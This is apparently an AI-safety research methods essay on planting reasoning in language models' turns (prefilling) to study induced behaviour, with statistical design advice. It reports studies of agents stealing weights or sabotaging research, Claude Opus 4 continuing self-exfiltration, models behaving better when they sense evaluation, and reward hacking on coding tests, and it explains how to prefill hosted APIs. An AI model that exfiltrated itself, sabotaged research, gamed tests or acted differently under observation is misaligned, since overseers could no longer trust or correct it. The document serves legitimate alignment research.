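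Two differences could explain why the paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the restyling experiment, in which another model's wording made detection much more likely. A single paraphrased sentence in a long chain gives a model far less to notice than an entirely restyled prefill. The two experiments also used different models. Restyling had large effects in Claude models, but the open-weight models in the restyling study detected almost nothing under the standard question.

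Inserted text was easier to notice when it clashed with the instructions. The same researchers told DeepSeek R1 to act as a harmful medical assistant and inserted a thought about giving ethical advice halfway through its reasoning. The model called out a foreign thought in 38% of these cases, but still gave harmful advice in 92%. Without an insertion, it called one out in 2% of cases. In another test, they told it to answer questions wrongly on purpose. It then reported tampering in 20% of cases where its reasoning was unaltered, often because it was confused about which wrong answer to choose. The false-positive rate can depend on the behaviour being induced, so it has to be measured under the same instructions that induce it.

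Before treating "me" as evidence that a model accepted the text, a researcher should check whether the model ever answers anything else. Wang and colleagues had prefills rewritten in absurd styles, with these detection rates:

| Tested model | Pirate dialect | All capitals | Cute internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
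| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Gemma 3 27B seemed unable to detect prefills in the main test, but it evidently can when the style is strange enough. DeepSeek V3 accepted nearly every text as its own, including paragraphs in pirate dialect, so its answer of "me" is little evidence that a subtler text seemed natural to it. The absurd styles may also have drawn some models into role-play, so the rates are a rough check rather than a measure of sensitivity.

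### Tests that continue misconduct

Whether the model treats the text as foreign matters for misalignment-continuation tests, where the planted text is a record of the model's own supposed misconduct. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts of AI agents misbehaving, for example by stealing model weights or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked that they looked realistic. The researchers cut each one off late in the misconduct and had the tested model write the next message. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%.

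A model may refuse to continue because it sees that the actions are wrong, in which case it would also stop if it had started them itself. It may instead refuse because it recognises the prefill, and might still continue misconduct that it had really begun. Or it may behave well because it recognises a test. Newer models generally did better, but they may also be better at recognising prefills and tests, so the trend fits all three explanations. The difference matters because Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed that it had already begun one.

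When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 who had written the earlier messages, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. This figure has no false-positive control, so nobody knows how often Opus would disown its own misconduct. A control would require transcripts of severe misconduct that Opus had produced by itself, which are hard to obtain. The question also mentioned prefill attacks, and mentioning them tends to raise detection.

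Harmless transcripts offer a partial check on whether Opus 4.5 disowns text because it disapproves of it. On benign versions of the same tasks, its balanced accuracy was 50.0% with a basic question about authorship and 73.2% with the detailed one. It was much less reliable without misconduct to react to, so some of the 88% may reflect disapproval. Yet on the questions about ethics and power, Opus rejected objectionable text without disowning it, so disapproval does not always lead it to deny authorship. A proper control could use milder misconduct that a model sometimes commits unprompted, such as gaming coding tests. Researchers could then ask the model about both its own transcripts of that misconduct and inserted ones.

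In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes an assessment that the model can often tell evaluations from real use even when it does not say so, and adds that it misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. Searching the reasoning for remarks about a test would therefore miss some cases where the model recognises one. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, but is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. These are broad averages over different tests, but they provide no evidence that a model which suspects a test more often will also be harder to steer with planted text.

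## What model-generated reasoning carries besides its stated content

Reasoning written by the tested model mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar phrasing, but it is still an imperfect control. A prompt shaped the text, the model may have already favoured one option when it wrote it, and researchers often keep a passage because the behaviour followed it. Reused text can therefore have effects that its stated argument does not explain. It can also have almost no effect if the model settles on an answer before it reasons.

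### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues tested whether reasoning written under a hint still carries the hint's influence after the hint is removed. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

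They then cut each chain after its first sentence, after its second, and so on to the end. They put each opening after the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the openings got longer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post on an earlier version of the experiment, illustrates the size of the effect with a 30-sentence chain whose first eight sentences might raise the share of hinted answers from 10% to 30%.

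The hint also changed how the model reasoned. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. Reasoning models often write it before they reconsider a step, so the model probably reconsidered less often when given the hint. A cue can alter the reasoning even when the answer stays the same. *reasoning long jump*, another forum post, gives an example from the same model in which a small square marked the correct option. The model gave the same answer with and without the square, but with it used about 40% fewer tokens and fewer words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

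Reading a chain is a poor way to find such an influence, because what the chain omits may matter as much as what it includes. In informal tests for the earlier post, a smaller model found nothing wrong with the hinted reasoning, and frontier models often agreed with it even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own. However, a classifier using only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65–75% accuracy.

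Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because they think the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step. The rival explanation is that the model adopts the hinted answer at once and then writes a justification for it. Macar and colleagues prefer their account partly because such hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. Under either account, a researcher who reuses the text has the same problem, since the reasoning is biased towards an answer by a hint that the text doesn't mention.

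Incidental details in a prompt can also act as cues. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, but the names affected which sentences the model wrote, such as whether it called the candidate overqualified. Across eight résumés, the sentences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and white men's names. A researcher who collects such sentences may therefore also pick up the effect of the name, even though a sentence about overqualification looks neutral in isolation.

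### Selection by outcome

The hint may not explain the whole rise in the transplant experiment, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Such chains would tend to favour that answer even if the model had never seen a hint.

Let c be the opening of a chain, p(c) the probability that the model writes it without a hint, and r(c) the probability that it then answers B. The overall probability of B is p(B) = Σ p(c) · r(c). Among the runs that end in B, the opening c has probability p(c) · r(c) / p(B). If a researcher takes openings from those runs and lets the model continue again, the average probability of B is

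Σ p(c) · r(c)² / p(B) = p(B) + Var(r) / p(B),

where Var(r) is the variance of r(c) across openings. Selection therefore raises the rate unless every opening leads to B equally often. Suppose 80% of openings lead to B 5% of the time, and the other 20% lead to B 30% of the time. The model answers B in 10% of all runs, but openings taken from the runs that ended in B lead to it 20% of the time.

A researcher can also transplant reasoning chains that reached the hinted answer without a hint, to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of selecting chains by their answer. If the hinted answer is B and the model gives it in 10% of unhinted runs, 100 runs supply about ten such chains. If these chains raise the rate of B answers as much as the hinted chains do, there is no sign that the hint left anything extra in the text.

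The same check works for reasoning that a model wrote under a persona. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is a ruthless negotiator, collects its reasons for making a threat, and then removes the persona. She can then resample the model's reasoning to find passages that make the same argument. If the two sets of passages still differ in effect, that suggests the persona left something in the text besides the argument. If the model never makes the argument without the persona, she can't make this comparison and cannot claim that the argument alone caused the threats.

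### Reasoning that preceded misaligned answers

A forum post, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, reports a more direct test of selection by outcome. The model was Qwen3-32B with an adapter (a small set of added weights) trained on bad medical advice, which had made it emergently misaligned. For a previous post, *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor*, the author had sampled six answers to each of 2,000 legal and security questions and kept the questions that produced both aligned and misaligned answers. Qwen3-32B without the adapter judged the answers.

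For each of 300 questions, the author took one chain that had preceded a misaligned answer and one that had preceded an aligned answer, then added a chain of each kind from a different question as a control. The model then wrote four new responses after each chain.

| Reasoning placed in the model's turn | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Same question, had preceded an aligned answer | 54.3% |
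| Same question, had preceded a misaligned answer | 65.2% |
| Different question, had preceded an aligned answer | 70.1% |
| Different question, had preceded a misaligned answer | 69.9% |

The reported increase from misaligned reasoning is about 8%, but the two same-question rates in the table differ by 10.9 percentage points. Matching on the question makes the comparison informative because some questions provoke more misaligned answers than others. Without matching, the "misaligned" chains would have come disproportionately from those questions, and the subject of those questions could have explained the difference.

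Reasoning from a different question raised the rate to about 70%, whether it had originally led to a misaligned answer or an acceptable one. A researcher who compared only the last row with the first would have found an increase of almost 15 points and might have attributed it to the misaligned reasoning. The mismatch with the question may have confused the model, or the judge may have marked answers to the wrong question as misaligned.

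If the reasoning fully determined the outcome, the same-question rates would be 0% and 100%. They differed by 11 points, so most of the variation probably arose later, when the model wrote its answer or the judge rated it. Many of the chains that the author selected as misaligned were therefore probably unremarkable and happened to precede a harmful answer.

It is also unclear what in the text caused the 11 points. For the previous post, the author trained classifiers to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be misaligned. A classifier using word frequencies had an AUC of 0.591, and one using ModernBERT, a small language model, had 0.599. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random misaligned case above a random aligned one, so 0.5 is chance. When the author shuffled the labels within each question as a control, the AUC was still 0.569, because the reasoning reveals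 the topic and some topics produce more misalignment. The author concludes that text monitoring cannot detect the difference. However, these classifiers look for patterns shared across questions. The reasoning about a tenancy dispute could contain a plan to give specific bad advice, which a careful reader would recognise but the classifiers would miss.

Having another model paraphrase each chain would help separate the effect of content from that of wording. If the 11-point gap survived, the content would be the likely cause. If it disappeared, the original wording may have mattered, or the paraphrase may have dropped a claim.

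The result needs replication because it comes from one forum post about one modified model, with a single chain per outcome for each question, and the author excluded answers that reached the length limit. The rates are also slightly inconsistent. If the chains were fair samples of what the model writes, the two same-question rates, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, should average roughly 55.3%, the rate without supplied reasoning. They average about 60%. Choosing the questions based on only six runs each may have caused this, or the prefilling itself may have raised the rate.

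Selection by outcome also complicates EleutherAI's comparison of prefill sources, because the copy of the tested model supplied reasoning only from runs with an exploit. Adding reasoning from the copy's runs without an exploit would show how much of the copy's advantage came from this selection. It would also help with exploits that follow ordinary-looking reasoning, where a reader cannot tell from the text whether an exploit followed.

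### When the answer is already settled

Supplied reasoning may have no effect because the model did not need reasoning to reach its answer. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, which they used as a probe by scoring how closely a new question's activations point that way. They also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses per model and task with either an ellipsis or reasoning that implied the opposite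 answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

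On the anachronism task, the models rarely needed the reasoning, and the probe could predict their answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Yet substituting opposite reasoning changed more than half the answers. A model can therefore abandon an answer it already had when the text in its own turn supports a different one. Removing the reasoning tests whether the model depends on it, but not how the model will respond to a planted argument. The substituted text was also close to the model's own, because GPT-5 had made only small edits, such as negations, that kept the style and length and left the answer unstated.

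Whether a reasoning model settles on an answer early depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They cut the reasoning at successive points and predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the other model could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

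Behaviour induction usually concerns actions, which can also be predicted early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether two reasoning models would call a software tool before the models produced their first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9. They then added the "call a tool" direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the direction.

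In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music. With the added direction, the model wrote reasoning that concluded it should set the volume to 100. A researcher who collected this passage would have what looks like an argument for the tool call, although the intervention had pushed the model towards the call. The researchers altered the activations before and throughout the reasoning, so the experiment does not establish that the model had decided by the first token.

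An accurate probe also doesn't prove that the model has made a decision. Before any reasoning, the probe may detect a feature of the prompt that makes one action likely, such as the lack of a suitable tool. During the reasoning, it may detect the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in a puzzle. A probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be named. A probe alone is therefore not enough to establish when a model has settled on an answer.

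Other researchers test more directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, replaced a model's activations on the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. They measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell (Δ_cot) and compared this with the fall after the same replacement at random other tokens (Δ_ctrl):

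influence = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl).

A value of 0 means that disturbing the reasoning did no more damage than disturbing other text, a result called causal bypass. Both factual questions scored 0, while one logic problem scored 0.56. The method is more useful than these results, because the main test used eight problems and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and the highest score in the text (0.375) disagrees with the one in the results table. The reference answers also had log-probabilities between −12 and −25, so the model was unlikely to write any of them word for word.

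Cutting the reasoning short is a simpler way to study a behaviour and does not require access to activations. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) applies this to reward hacking. Models that had learned to exploit a loophole passed the tests even when the researchers cut their reasoning near the beginning, whereas models that solved the problems honestly passed only when the cut came near the end.

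Before inserting a sentence, a researcher can run the same test at the chosen point. If the model already makes a threat in 98 of 100 continuations, the rate has almost no room to rise, which would hide the influence of any inserted argument for threats. If the model also makes the threat when forced to act immediately, the rest of its reasoning is probably unnecessary for the decision. However, the instruction to act immediately is itself off-policy, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be why forced answers were less reliable in smaller models.

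She can then test whether any text changes the model's decision at that point by inserting reasoning from runs of the same prompt in which the model made no threat. If this reasoning lowers the threat rate and her handwritten caution does not, the decision could still be changed, and her sentence failed for some other reason. If neither lowers it, the model may have already decided, and the handwritten sentence's failure is weak evidence about its phrasing.

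### What human-written reasoning avoids

Handwritten reasoning cannot carry over a hint or persona that the researcher has since removed from a model's prompt. It also does not come from a model already inclined towards the behaviour, and the researcher does not have to select it from runs in which the behaviour followed. A person can include the same number of doubts in the argument for each option, whereas a model that favours one option may leave out the doubts about it.

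Human-written text can easily lose these advantages. A writer usually knows which behaviour the study is meant to induce and may argue for it more forcefully than against it. If she tries 20 drafts on the model and keeps the one that produced the most threats, she is selecting by outcome, just like someone who picks reasoning chains from successful runs, and part of that draft's success may be luck. If she imitates transcripts in which the model made threats, she may copy their lack of second thoughts as well as their style.

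Human-written reasoning does not help when the model's decision is already settled, because the model will make the same choice whoever wrote the sentence. It also makes any subject it mentions more prominent. For example, a sentence against blackmail may lead a model to consider blackmail when it had not done so before.

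## Designing an experiment that separates source from content

Human-written and model-generated reasoning have different weaknesses, so a researcher who uses only one of them can't tell how far her result depends on that choice. A crossed design has four conditions, with target text, which argues for the behaviour, and neutral text, which does not, from each source. The difference in behaviour between target and neutral text from the same source measures the effect of the argument. If that difference varies between the sources, the effect depends on where the text came from.

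### The claim and the place

Suppose a researcher again wants to test whether time pressure makes a coding model cheat, this time by putting the argument in the model's own turn. Because "deadlines cause cheating" is too broad to test, she could ask whether adding a thought about a close deadline to this model's reasoning, just before it writes the solution, raises the share of runs in which it hard-codes the outputs the tests expect.

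She also has to decide why she is comparing sources. If she only cares about deadlines, she needs two sources to check that her result does not depend on one style of writing. If she wants to know whether human text is an adequate substitute for the model's own, the difference between the sources is her main result. She should write down her purpose, and how large a difference would matter, before she sees any data.

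All four cells need the same place for the text, so that a difference in position can't pass for an effect of the source.

### Target and neutral text from each source

Giving the human writer and the model the same short brief keeps the content of their texts similar. The target brief might contain three reasons to cheat: the deadline is in ten minutes, a full solution would take longer, and the tests check only four known outputs. The neutral brief could contain three claims about the same task that give no reason to cheat, such as that the function takes a list, returns a whole number and needs a descriptive name. The neutral text shows the effect of interrupting the model with any extra sentences. A passage about the weather would be a poor choice because it would change the subject as well as remove the argument.

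Several people should write the human texts, and each should write both kinds, because results can depend heavily on the individual author. The tested model should also write many texts of each kind, preferably with a few of its ordinary answers to imitate, because text it writes on request can be quite unlike those answers.

The researcher has to apply the same selection rule to both sources, so they can't keep only the model texts that led to cheating while using all the human texts.

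### Matching the texts and checking their meaning

The human-written and model-generated texts should match in length, number of sentences, grammatical person, layout, whether they stop mid-sentence and whether they end with a decision. If the human text ends with "So I'll hard-code the outputs" and the model text ends before a decision is made, the two differ in content as well as source.

The experimenter should record each text's log-probability but does not need to match the texts on it. The source can matter partly through phrasing that is unfamiliar to the model, so matching on log-probability would narrow the question to whether the source matters for other reasons.

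Then she removes the source labels, shuffles the texts and gives them to readers who do not know the hypothesis. For each text, the readers write down which action it supports, list its reasons and rate how strongly it argues. Wang and colleagues automated part of this check with Claude Haiku 4.5, and dropped any item where the model could not identify the favoured option from the text alone. This confirms which option a text favours but not how strongly it argues, and two texts in favour of cheating can still differ in how many reasons they give. If a text fails the check, she should replace it or drop the whole matched set of four, because dropping only the failed text would leave the cells with different tasks.

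### The baseline and the runs

Before the main experiment, the researcher runs the model without any inserted text. If it already cheats in nearly every run, she needs tests that are harder to game or a different task. She also compares these runs with runs that use her neutral text, to check that the text doesn't change the rate of cheating. A sentence about choosing a descriptive name, for example, might lower the rate by making the model more careful in general.

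*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that includes two other useful checks. One compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The other uses cases with a known effect. In the cheating experiment, she could run one neutral cell twice and add a text that should certainly induce cheating, such as an explicit plan to copy the expected outputs. If the plan changes nothing, the text may not be reaching the model, or the score may not be measuring the behaviour.

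The experimenter should run the cells in random order, because a provider can change a hosted model partway through an experiment. Whoever scores the outputs should score only the text the model wrote after the insertion, without knowing which cell it came from. A program can detect hard-coded outputs, but many behaviours need a judge. Wang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.917. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and equals 1 when judges always agree.

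### Calculating the effects

Suppose every run uses a new task, and each cell has 200 runs. These are the invented results:

| Source | Target text | Neutral text | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12% (24 runs) | 10% (20 runs) | 2 points |
| Model-generated | 31% (62 runs) | 9% (18 runs) | 22 points |

The content effect is the target rate minus the neutral rate for one source. The main result is the difference between the two content effects:

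D = (0.31 − 0.09) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Each rate p comes from n runs and has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With independent cells, the variances add up, so the standard error of D is

√[(0.31 × 0.69 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 200] ≈ 0.050,

or about 5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 10 to 30 points. The model-generated argument therefore had a larger effect than the human-written one in this experiment.

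The human-written argument may still have had some effect. The interval for its effect runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the data are consistent with no effect, a modest increase or a small decrease. The researcher also shouldn't infer that the sources differ merely because one content effect is statistically significant and the other is not. This can happen even when the two effects are similar, so she has to calculate D and its interval directly.

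Without the neutral cells, she would have compared 31% with 12% and found a difference of 19 points, almost the same as D. But if the model-generated neutral text had produced 28%, the content effect for model-generated text would have been only 3 points, and nearly all of the 19-point gap would have come from something other than the argument. A report therefore needs the rates and counts for every cell.

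The choice between percentage points and odds can matter when the neutral rates are far apart. A rise from 5% to 10% is much smaller in percentage points than a rise from 40% to 58%, yet both roughly double the odds. In the example, the neutral rates are almost equal, and both scales lead to the same conclusion. The target text multiplies the odds of cheating by about 1.2 when people wrote it and by about 4.5 when the model did.

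### Many runs on few scenarios

Good scenarios take time to write, so researchers often reuse a few. The runs are then not independent in the way the calculation assumes. If the argument works in one scenario but not in another, 20 more runs of each add little information about scenarios in general.

Suppose the researcher has only ten tasks and runs each one 20 times per cell. She still has 200 runs per cell, but she should calculate D for each task and use the variation between the ten results:

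standard error = s / √10,

where s is their standard deviation. If the true difference were the same for every task, chance alone would make s about 16 points, and the standard error would again be about 5. If the true difference also varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, s would be about 30 and the standard error about 9. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction. It would run from about −1 to 41 points, so she could no longer rule out that the sources work equally well.

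More runs on the same ten tasks could not reduce the standard error below 25/√10, or about 8 points. If she instead used 40 tasks with five runs each, the total number of runs would stay the same and the standard error would be about 6 points.

Standard errors that allow for such groups are called clustered. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that they can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, citing *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for the groups by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. In the cheating experiment, she would draw tasks at random with replacement, keep every run of each task drawn, recalculate D, and repeat this thousands of times. This method needs a reasonable number of tasks, since ten tasks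 cannot represent much variety however often she resamples them.

Using the same tasks in all four cells helps, because an easy task then affects every cell. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers. It reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could if they pair results by question and average over repeated answers.

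Runs are also grouped by inserted text, and the texts by author. Two hundred runs with one handwritten sentence give a precise estimate of that sentence's effect but very little evidence about human writing in general. With several authors, the researcher should check whether the result holds for most of them or depends on one.

### Reading the results

The table gives a tentative interpretation of each pattern. "Works" means the target text produces the behaviour clearly more often than neutral text from the same source.

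| Pattern | First reading | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources work | The argument affects the behaviour in more than one style | Whether the two effects differ by an amount that matters |
| Only the model's text works | Human phrasing may have hidden the effect, or the model's text may contain something extra | People reword the model's text, and the model rewords theirs |
| Only the human text works | The human text may argue more strongly or add an idea that the model rarely has | Give both sources the same list of reasons |
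| Neither works | The argument may have no influence here, or no text may work at this point | A text that should certainly work, and an earlier insertion point |
| Neutral text works as well as target text | The interruption or the neutral text itself may have changed the behaviour | Runs without inserted text, and different neutral texts |

The invented results fit the second row. They show that the source made a difference, but not why. To find out, people could rewrite the model's target texts in their own style while keeping every reason. If the rate stays near 31%, the reasons in the model's texts account for most of the effect, and the blind readers failed to notice something missing from the original human texts. If the rate falls to about 12%, the wording was probably responsible, provided the rewrites kept the whole argument.

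When only the human text induces the behaviour, another possible explanation is that the model's text repeats what the model would have written next anyway, so inserting it would add little.

The comparison with no inserted text is essential for the last row. If the rate is 10% without an insertion and about 30% with either kind of text, the insertion changed the behaviour but the argument didn't. If all the rates are about 10%, neither text had an effect, and the result belongs in the fourth row.

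### The last line as a confound

The ending of the text needs particular care because models sometimes copy a stated conclusion. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested this with open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models received GSM8K maths problems with worked solutions that ended in "The answer is" and a number.

With intact solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly. Errors in the first or middle third of a solution did not reduce accuracy, but errors in the final third cut it to 21%. This drop occurred mainly because the final third contained the written answer, not because the last steps of the reasoning matter most. When Garcia replaced the sentence that stated the answer with filler and kept the rest, errors in the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76.

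Garcia also used a crossed design, with 300 problems per cell, to separate the effect of the reasoning steps from that of the final line. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| Steps in the solution | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the final line matters far more than the reasoning. When the final line was correct, correct steps improved accuracy by only 5 points, but accuracy could hardly have risen further. When the final line was wrong, correct steps improved accuracy by 38 points. A study that reported only the conditions with a correct final line would have missed most of the steps' effect.

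Garcia describes the corruption test as a replication of the one by Lanham and colleagues. But when Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, the model itself wrote everything after it, including the conclusion, so the confound applies less directly to their results. The confound also appears to shrink in larger models. When the steps were correct and the final line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 59 of 100 cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1 of 100 under the same protocol.

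The experiments also show how hard it is to write neutral text. In one version, the filler was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. A plainer filler, "The calculation above gives the result.", raised accuracy to 27%, still far below the model's 61% with the original solutions. In another test, three neutral fillers gave accuracies of 75%, 61% and 70%. Anyone who tests only one neutral text could mistake a quirk of that text for an effect of the argument.

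The minus signs also affected the scoring. In one test of Qwen 2.5-7B with a wrong final line, the model was scored as following that line in 30% of cases when the sign had to match and in 100% when it did not. Its accuracy was zero under both rules. Researchers should settle such scoring rules before they compare the cells.

### A non-significant difference between sources

A model might discount the steps in a pre-written solution because it did not write them, and therefore rely on the final line. If so, it should resist a wrong final line better when the steps are its own. To test this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 300 problems and kept the 147 correct solutions. Garcia then gave each one a wrong final line and returned it to the model.

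The model followed the wrong line in 69% of cases, compared with 63% of the 500 cases that used pre-written solutions (p = 0.240). Garcia concludes that the effect does not depend on who wrote the chain.

A p-value of 0.240 means that, if the two underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 24% of such experiments. This does not show that the rates are equal. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 points, so the model could plausibly follow the wrong line 15 points more often after its own steps. If the objection were right, the rate would be substantially lower for the model's own solutions, but the interval extends to only 3 points lower. Garcia's result is therefore good evidence against the objection for this small model, but weak evidence that the source makes no difference.

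To show that two sources are practically equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and show that any larger difference is unlikely. The usual test requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within the margin. Here that interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the test fails. Even if the true rates were identical, she would need nearly 400 solutions of each kind for an 80% chance of passing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes equivalence tests of this type, with bounds fixed in advance.

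The two groups in Garcia's comparison also used different sets of problems. The model had already solved the 147 problems in one group. It answered 12% of these correctly without any solution in the prompt, against 6% in the other group, which suggests that they were easier. Pre-written solutions to the same 147 problems would have made a fairer comparison. Garcia supplied the wrong final line in both groups, so the solutions differed in the source of their steps but not of their final line.

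### Which interfaces allow supplied reasoning

The full design requires placing text in the model's own turn, known as prefilling. Models with open weights are the safest choice, because prefilling a hosted model depends on the provider's current rules. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and they report that needing prefill support limited their choice of models.

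As of November 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a test feature that accepts supplied reasoning for the model's current turn. The researcher puts the text in a separate reasoning field and marks the message as a prefix. The service does not return log-probabilities for this text. She should run a short pilot in which the supplied reasoning stops mid-sentence, to see whether the model continues reasoning or goes straight to its answer.

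Anthropic's newer models are unsuitable for the full design because they can reject prefills. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both do, according to Anthropic's migration guide, and Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can too, according to the company's release notes. Anthropic currently plans to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that Wang and colleagues studied, from its own service on 30 November 2026.

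Moving a model's encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another is an unreliable alternative. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that this model can read reasoning from some Claude models but not from the Fable or Mythos models. If a request contains reasoning the model can't read, the service removes it and processes the request anyway. A researcher could then find no effect in any run because the model never received the text, though turning on an optional setting would alert her to the removals. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is also dropped without an error when an unlinked account sends it, which would affect another team trying to replicate her experiment. Anthropic also restricts editing the context around reasoning, which it says is to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Since she can't write encrypted reasoning by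 hand, this method could supply only the model-generated half of the design.

Third-party documentation can be out of date. The *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects to many providers, lists Anthropic alongside DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting prefills, without excluding the newer Claude models that reject them. Researchers should check the developer's own documentation for the exact model and then send a test request, such as one that puts an arbitrary word in the supplied reasoning and asks for it in the answer. If the model never produces the word, the text may not have reached it.

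### When only demonstrations or instructions are possible

The crossed design also works with demonstrations, but it then supports a different claim. The researcher keeps the example tasks and solutions identical in all four cells, changes only the reasoning between each task and its solution, and adds a condition without any reasoning. If the target reasoning raises the rate of the behaviour above the rate in that added condition, she can conclude that reasoning in examples influences the model on new tasks, but not that the model would act on the same thought in its own turn.

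Anthropic's migration guide recommends replacing prefills with system prompt instructions. This may suit a developer who wants a particular output format, but instructing the model to follow certain reasoning would also test whether it obeys, which changes the claim the experiment can support. To test the argument itself, the researcher can present the text in the user's message as notes on the task, with the same introduction in every condition.

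An experimenter can also vary what the model is told about who wrote the notes. The introduction attributes them to a colleague in half the runs and to the model itself in the other half. Combined with two actual sources and two kinds of content, this gives eight conditions. If the attribution changes the model's behaviour regardless of who actually wrote the notes, the stated source has an effect separate from that of the wording.

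If a hosted model accepts an edited conversation history, an experimenter can place the reasoning in a fabricated earlier answer and then ask a new question. This is similar to a prefill, except that the reasoning is already a complete statement, which the model can defend or revise rather than continue.

Running the crossed design twice on an open-weight model, once with prefilled reasoning and once with demonstrations, can help show how much the choice of method matters. If the results are similar, a demonstration result from the hosted model is somewhat better evidence of how that model would respond to prefilled reasoning. The evidence is still indirect, because the hosted model may respond differently to the two methods.
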